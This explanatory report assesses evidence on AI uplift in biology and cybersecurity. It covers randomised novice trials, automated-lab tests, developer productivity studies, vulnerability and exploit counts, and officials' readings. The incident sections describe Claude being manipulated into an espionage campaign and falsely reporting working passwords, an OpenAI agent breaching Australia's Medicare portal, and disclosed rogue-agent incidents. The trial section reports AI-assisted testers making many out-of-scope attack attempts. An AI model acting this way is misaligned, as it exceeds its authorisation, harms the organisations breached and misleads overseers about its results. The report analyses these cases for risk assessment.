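The remaining errors are mostly in perception and judgement, such as miscounting colonies or ranking the decisive experiment second, and more knowledge will not fix them. Astra's response to one-sentence hints suggests that it can already make some of the judgements it misses, but does not do so unprompted. A training method that corrected this could raise scores quickly.

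Training of that kind is harder in biology because success is slower and more expensive to check than in programming. DeepTech深科技 describes a similar attempt with physical experiments, a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam run by a group of universities and automated laboratories. Seven models proposed experiments, machines carried them out, and the models used the measurements to plan the next round. Although the researchers chose cheap, fast chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour, the 4,079 experiments averaged 11 minutes of machine time each. At that rate, a million attempts would occupy one machine for more than 20 years, and experiments with living cells are often slower still.

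Simulated laboratories are so far a poor substitute for real ones. GPT-5.5 scored 91 out of 100 when it optimised mixtures in a simulated laboratory and 16 in the real ones. On the hardest mixing task, with eight ingredients, none of 54 real runs met the strict standard within the allowed number of rounds. When the researchers secretly introduced an error into the equipment, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round.

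Models can achieve a lot when a laboratory provides quick feedback. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells. After six rounds, the cost of the protein was about 40% below the previous best. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 also made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. In both projects, the result was easy to measure and a laboratory could repeat the procedure many times. If automated laboratories make this true of more of biology, the field's slower pace may not last.

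## Trials that compare people with and without AI

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns what a novice could do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. Researchers therefore run trials in which some people have AI and others do not. They call the difference between the two groups' results "uplift".

### Why chance should decide who gets AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI. Other differences between people then tend to even out, so a large gap in results probably comes from the AI. A single success is weaker evidence, because a student who completes a difficult experiment with a chatbot might also have succeeded with textbooks and videos. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is not much better, because the keenest or most skilled may be the first to take it up. A trial's result also reflects what happens between the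 model's answer and the finished work, including whether people ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

The main drawback of such trials is that they become outdated quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. These tests were fairly easy to rerun on new models, but to update a laboratory trial, researchers have to recruit new novices and watch them work for weeks. Developers have usually replaced the models by the time the results come out.

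### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in the first group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

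Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

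Active Site had registered its main outcome in advance, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
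| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

In the last row, nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

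### What the null result can exclude

The upper end of that interval makes a threefold improvement unlikely, at least for these models, novices and tasks, but a twofold improvement remains quite possible. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In a survey before the results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group did, so the true rate with AI is unlikely to be above about 13%, and the forecast for that group was clearly too high. But the forecasters also expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial did not rule that out.

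Small gains at each stage could also compound into a large one. If AI raised the chance of success by a quarter on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly double the chance of completing all three (1.25³ = 1.95). A trial of this size would probably not have detected such gains.

The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did best on cell culture, where they succeeded about six days earlier on average than people without it. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

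At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. Anyone who gets further on a task is counted at several steps in a row, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it suggests that AI helped novices get started even when they did not finish.

Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. It is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

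Active Site concluded that there was probably no large effect, which matters for estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift. Active Site's 2025 results make a fivefold effect implausible for the models of that time. They don't cover everything a real attempt would involve, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

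### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

One possible explanation for the weak result was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. If this was the main barrier, better models might not help much. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND tested this explanation by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In November, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice.

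They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, which starts with a planning problem that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. According to the original analysis, of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That made it look as if nearly everyone had a sound plan and most then failed at the lab work.

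But many participants had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

The 41% figure is a best case, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Correct advice at this one step could therefore have produced a substantial uplift instead of none. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill remained a serious barrier.

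Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and gave much more reliable answers to badly written questions. This could matter a lot for novices, who often don't know which details a model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial could find greater uplift.

### Why better advice is not yet measured uplift

Nobody has published a repeat of the eight-week trial with 2026 models. More accurate answers to old questions cannot replace one, because a novice who gets a different first answer will ask a different second question. The novice may also leave out something important, distrust a correct answer or make a mistake while following it. Participants who get past one step can still fail at the next. Even if all of them had assembled the DNA correctly, they would still have had to produce the virus, which few people in either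 group managed.

Current models also make serious planning errors. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete procedures for the same general kind of DNA work. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but passed only 27% of the full protocol tasks, and it failed 14 of the 50 in all ten attempts. It rarely lacked basic knowledge. More often, its plans contained an error that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for, so *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that expert review is still necessary. A novice cannot provide that review but, with a real laboratory, might discover the error when the experiment fails.

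Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on novices' lack of skill as a safeguard. The Active Site results partly support them. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves within eight weeks. Most participants failed the other two core tasks, with or without AI.

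### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater uplift in a trial by Scale AI and SecureBio that required no laboratory work. Novices worked on problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI.

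After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. This does not mean that a novice with AI would beat a virologist with AI.

The type of work explains the difference from the laboratory trial better than the age of the models does, because both trials used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On a written test, the model can supply the entire answer, and the novice only has to pass it on. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while people with AI averaged 25%.

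Written questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before a model can help. A test with many questions can also detect a gain that a trial would miss if it recorded only whether each person completed three difficult tasks.

How much AI helps also depends on what other resources people have. The exception among the eight tests was a long virology task, on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and think this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding and explaining information that people with only the internet could not find in time.

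The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests because only ten people answered the written questions, and they switched between conditions in a fixed, not random, order. Their individual strengths and habits could have affected thousands of words of answers. But a rise from 5% to 28% on a single test is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Planning studies fall between written tests and laboratory trials. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model, and others had only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth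 of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the developer then added safeguards and retested the model.

In biology, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift, though experts rated the model's advice as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans made with AI. Expert-level advice therefore did not reliably produce better plans. A smaller benefit could have fallen short of the study's strict standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

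### A comparable trial in cybersecurity

In security, a trial can let people use AI on the actual work if the target is a test network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Beyond Automation* (2026) with penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They recruited 40 participants, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network.

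| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI found more than their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. This trial was much smaller than Active Site's, but its result was far clearer because the effect was large and most people in both groups achieved something the researchers could count. Yu and colleagues also scored the findings by severity, and serious findings accounted for most of the difference in scores, but the person with the highest individual score didn't have AI.

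Working alone in the same network for the same length of time, the AI agent produced 22 findings, more than the average person with AI. But it never got into the internal network, whereas 13 of the people using it did. People therefore seem to have added something the agent lacked, unlike in the written biology tests. In the interactions that Yu and colleagues examined, people often chose the next target or told the agent to keep working on something that had blocked it. However, they ran the agent alone only once, so another run might have got further.

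The researchers used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. It is not one of the year's leading models, so the trial does not measure how much GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5 would help. The participants already knew something about security, so the trial also does not show how much AI helps complete novices.

Counting findings alone would miss the harm that out-of-scope actions can cause. The AI group made 505 attempts against machines or networks it had no permission to test, compared with eight in the group without AI. Four people accounted for 87% of those attempts, but the problem was common even without them. On a real assignment, an AI-assisted tester might find more weaknesses but also disrupt systems the client had told them to leave alone.

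### Developers who would not work without AI

In the best-known software trial, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When they used AI, it was usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

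METR's evidence for a slowdown was not overwhelming, since its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer with AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method designed for small samples, and the new interval just includes zero. The same data also support an estimate that work took 24% more hours with AI, because total hours give more weight to long tasks. Even with an average slowdown, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without it.

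In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI helped.

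Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out tasks with such large time savings makes a trial underestimate the average benefit, perhaps substantially.

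METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also reported differences in the quality of the finished work, which a comparison of hours would miss. Maintainers often reject AI-written code that passes its tests.

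METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. This is plausible because most of these problems push the estimate down, but nobody knows by how much. Asking developers is not a reliable way to find out, because the first group was so wrong about its own speed. In May, METR (2026) called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

Biology trials may run into the same difficulty as more students depend on AI. Four people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for the study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

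Researchers can compare two models instead of asking some people to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, which a computer can score, and didn't measure how either group would have done without AI. If METR repeated it with each major release, the results could show whether people's gains from new models come steadily or in jumps.

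## What has been observed outside tests

Researchers can choose the conditions in trials and simulated networks, but in records of real use, several things have usually changed at once. In security, discovering a flaw, repairing it, exploiting it and harming a victim are separate events, and any of them can become more common without the next doing so. In 2026, discoveries rose much faster than repairs or attacks, and there are hardly any public measures of harm.

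### Twice as many recorded flaws

When someone reports a software flaw publicly, it normally gets a CVE number, an identifier from a shared international catalogue. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

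Forecasters kept underestimating the rise in CVEs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a team that forecast a total of roughly 66,000 at mid-year, when the count was running more than 46% ahead of the team's original forecast. By September the expected total was 96,000, and CVE.ICU's count passed that with more than six weeks of the year left.

Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, listed 57,883 for the first eight months. The difference between that figure and CVE.ICU's November total implies a further rise to about 16,000 a month after August, though the two trackers may count differently.

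### Searching harder and searching better

The number of flaws people find depends on how many searches they run and how often a search succeeds. If one search in 50 turns up a new flaw, doubling the searches from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the count from 20 to 40 without any improvement in the model. Cheap models make it affordable to search code that nobody had time to read before. The count could fall even as models improve, once the easier flaws in popular software are gone.

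*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports VulnCheck's informed judgement that researchers found most of the year's security flaws with the help of AI. Two research projects that track AI-assisted discoveries had together identified only 1,061 by mid-year, about 3% of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half. Many researchers probably don't mention that they used AI, so the true share could be far higher.

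Anthropic's models did not directly cause the doubling. VulnCheck credited the company with finding 442 flaws by 9 November, less than half a percent of the total. Most of the rise must have come from many other people and tools, so the rise is poor evidence for the jump that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview.

More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which would also raise the count even if nobody found more vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found a fairly smooth rise at most of the largest issuers and sudden increases at a few, notably the code-sharing site GitHub. But Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* found large rises by May at individual suppliers, including 563% for Chrome and 157% for Mozilla, which new issuers are unlikely to explain. Garrity considered these rises consistent with wider use of AI, but warned that not every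 increase could be attributed to it.

### From report to repair

Large companies have fixed security flaws far faster than ever before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand that month, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). In May, Anthropic wrote that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had contained over five times the usual number of patches.

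Governments have begun to use the models on their own systems. Martin describes a British pilot, planned for four weeks, that officials extended to live government networks after it began. It found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, and repairs there have lagged well behind. Anthropic's public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such projects is the most detailed public record of what followed Project Glasswing. The May figures in the table come from Openwall (2026) and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last row is calculated.

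| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers need time to write and test a patch.

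Even the 12% figure is disputed. A VulnCheck review, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported. Their sum, 5,083, is almost exactly the dashboard's total, so the disagreement is over how many of the same reports led to a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had found a similar mismatch in September, with 421 flaws patched on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Late updates to the ledger might explain some of the difference. On either count, at least seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

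Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Six outside firms reproduce the findings and judge their severity. By November they had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94% of those as real, including flaws that were already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review.

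The 4,458 unpatched reports are not all equally urgent. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also notes that only one of Mythos Preview's five reported findings in curl was a vulnerability. The ledger includes 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

A patch protects only those who install it. The NCSC notes that even hackers linked to foreign states often exploit flaws for which a patch has been available for some time.

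### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Over the same period the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%, so the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 1.4%, compared with 2.7% in late 2023. In mid-November, according to Cornelißen, VulnCheck still put the ratio at about 1.4%.

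Even if attackers use a constant share of flaws, the number that defenders must deal with urgently doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would use 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of all flaws recorded that year, so the share has varied from year to year. If 1.4% of the 100,222 flaws recorded by mid-November were exploited, the total would be about 1,400, almost 60% more than in all of 2025. But Zero Day Clock, which merges VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 for the first eight months. Additions would have had to more than triple from that monthly rate to reach 1,400 by mid-November. The true number is probably lower, and the 1.4% figure may be based largely on data from the first half of the year.

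The ratio also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. About 30% of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack, so they belong to earlier years' totals. Attackers may first use some of this autumn's flaws in 2027. For reasons like these, and because the rules for issuing CVE numbers changed, Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other.

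Three lists of exploited flaws, compared with themselves a year earlier, give a better idea of the trend.

| Who counts | 2025 | 2026 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 in the year | 495 in January–June | +12% |
| Google | 127 in the year | 141 in January–August | +67% |
| US government catalogue | 224 | 324 by 27 November | +45% |

The last row comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Trend Micro gives 245 for the full year 2025, so the 224 is presumably the total to the same date. The first two changes are calculated from monthly averages. Each organisation has its own rules for what to include, which probably explains much of the spread. All three lists grew, but more slowly than the number of published flaws.

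Officials' statements fit this pattern. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported much the same at the start of November. The NCSC has also described an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements are compatible, because some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and a real increase can still be much smaller than the increase in vulnerabilities discovered.

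It is less clear that attackers have become faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But the share of flaws that attackers used before publication or within a month after it was about 38% in both periods. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the data.

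Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly software flaws are found and exploited. According to Greig, the researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using flaws that are already public, rather than to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may be using language models to study patches and announcements. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, and six groups of attackers were using it within seven days of its disclosure.

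That case shows how a discovery meant to help defenders can also help attackers, but it does not seem typical. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, so these flaws do not look unusually dangerous. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

None of these lists measures harm, because a flaw counts once whether an attacker uses it against one company or ten thousand. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. A small business may spend a weekend repairing its site after such a break-in, or the break-in may expose its customers' data.

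### Attacks and accidents involving AI agents

Individual incidents can show details that totals leave out, such as how much of an attack the AI carried out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

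Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions in each operation. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. It sometimes made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. These findings come from Anthropic, which had access to conversations that outsiders could not see. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

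Real attacks became highly automated before any model could finish a long simulated attack alone. The campaign took place about half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same September, could reliably complete only security tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. People can evidently run a large operation with such a model if they divide the work and make the main decisions themselves.

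In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If a government can be unaware for about three months that an AI agent has entered one of its systems, an absence of reported attacks in September is weak evidence about what happened over the summer. The counts above also depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

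In July, there was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Google said that Gemini had breached three companies in one such test. In most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

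Those breaches are therefore evidence more of poor containment and weak security in the systems that were breached than of advanced skill. An older model might have managed many of them if testers had given it the same freedom and enough time. Persistence could still make a newer model more dangerous, since an agent that tries every exposed password will sometimes find one that works.

If Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is right, attackers can hand most of an operation to an AI. This single case does not show how common such operations are, because nobody knows how many went undetected or how many similar attempts failed. It also does not show that the attackers needed AI, which would require knowing what the same group would have achieved with its usual tools and the same number of people.

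### AI-written code and AI-led research

The change in everyday work is easier to see in software, and the most striking figures come from Anthropic itself. In an October 2026 securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

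The first figure is the share of code that Claude wrote. It does not mean that Claude did 90% of the engineering, because engineers increasingly tell the model what to build and then review its work. A company could also reach 90% without getting more done, if its engineers asked a model for code they used to type themselves.

The 45-fold increase is in the volume of code, which is a poor guide to its value. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity would double the pace of AI progress, which is about the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic. If code volume measured productivity, a 45-fold rise should have had a much larger effect. The added code is probably worth less per line, and writing code was probably only one of several things holding the research back. When code is easy to produce, people write programs they will use only once, and experiments still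 have to wait for computing power.

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to overrate an AI's contribution to work it shared with a person, the figure will be too high, although a constant bias would not by itself explain a steep rise.

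The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a qualitative step or gradual growth, because the measure only records whether Claude led each project. If Claude's part in many similar projects grew slowly, it could still go from helping to leading in most of them within a few months. The average share of each project that Claude carried out would show whether the underlying change was as abrupt.

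Anthropic has an interest in these numbers because it sells Claude to other companies as a programmer, and the filing was part of its preparation to sell shares. But a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. That gives Anthropic a reason to be careful with a figure it can count, such as its share of AI-written code, though the research estimate depends more on judgement.

The figures also may not apply to other employers. Anthropic's staff know the models unusually well, can use unreleased versions and have strong reasons to try them on everything. A bank with old software and strict rules about changing it would probably see a smaller effect from the same model.

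### The thin record in biology

Biology has no public equivalent of the CVE catalogue or the lists of exploited flaws. Nobody counts the experiments that frontier models made possible or the dangerous projects they advanced. Developers see some attempts at misuse in their users' conversations, but they have good reasons to publish few details. They also cannot see how people use open-weight models that run on the users' own computers.

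The clearest published benefits come from projects that the models' developers helped to run. In one, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to lower the cost of protein production in a real laboratory. But this was a demonstration on a problem chosen to suit automation, and it does not show how much ordinary laboratories gain from the models they use every day.

No publicly documented case of biological misuse is comparable to the espionage campaign. This is only mildly reassuring about the models released so far, because biological attacks are too rare for a change in their number to be visible.

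If a certain kind of serious attack happened on average once every 20 years and AI doubled the rate, the chance of a year without one would fall from about 95% to 90%. Even over five years, the chance of seeing none would still be 61%, compared with 78% at the old rate. Biologists could therefore wait decades for evidence that rare attacks had doubled, while security researchers can spot a doubling in exploited flaws within months.

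## How officials, developers and sceptics read the results

Cybersecurity has produced the most dramatic results, so most of the public argument about qualitative steps is about that field. The participants disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. British officials have announced a step change, an industry body has told the US Congress that progress is on trend, and some academics and security practitioners expect the gains to matter less in practice than in tests.

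### Officials who see a step change

The NCSC published its December statement, by Peter Haigh, in response to AISI's Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. It also thought that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

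This is a strong argument for anyone who has to decide what to protect. A company may have left an old system online because breaking into it would have taken more skilled labour than the data were worth. If a model can now do that work for a few hundred dollars, the company should reconsider, even if progress towards the model was steady.

The NCSC concludes from a first completion that the world is about to change. Its headline is bolder than its argument. It does not seem to be claiming a trend break, because its own summary refers to the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models. It also cautions that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, although detection helps only if they respond in time.

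Anthropic and OpenAI use similar language to make different claims. Anthropic's "step-change" in building exploits claims a break from the earlier trend, while OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra means the company judged that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

The warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, came earlier and is mainly a forecast. On 22 June, the leaders of the five countries' cyber security agencies wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They gave a timeline of months, not years.

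The agencies predicted change in the world and made a weaker claim about surprise. A gain can exceed an industry's expectations and still follow a trend that the industry had ignored. The agencies cited no test results and did not say what would count as a transformation, so their forecast is hard to check.

CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies expected abilities like those of the restricted models to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to limit access. That prediction has held up well, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were released in November. The evidence that AI is transforming attacks is weaker, because counts of exploited flaws have risen much more slowly than counts of discovered ones.

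### Old weaknesses at a new scale

On 3 November, four weeks before the step-change statement, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, seemed to play down the novelty. Martin reported that Horne saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a vast scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally.

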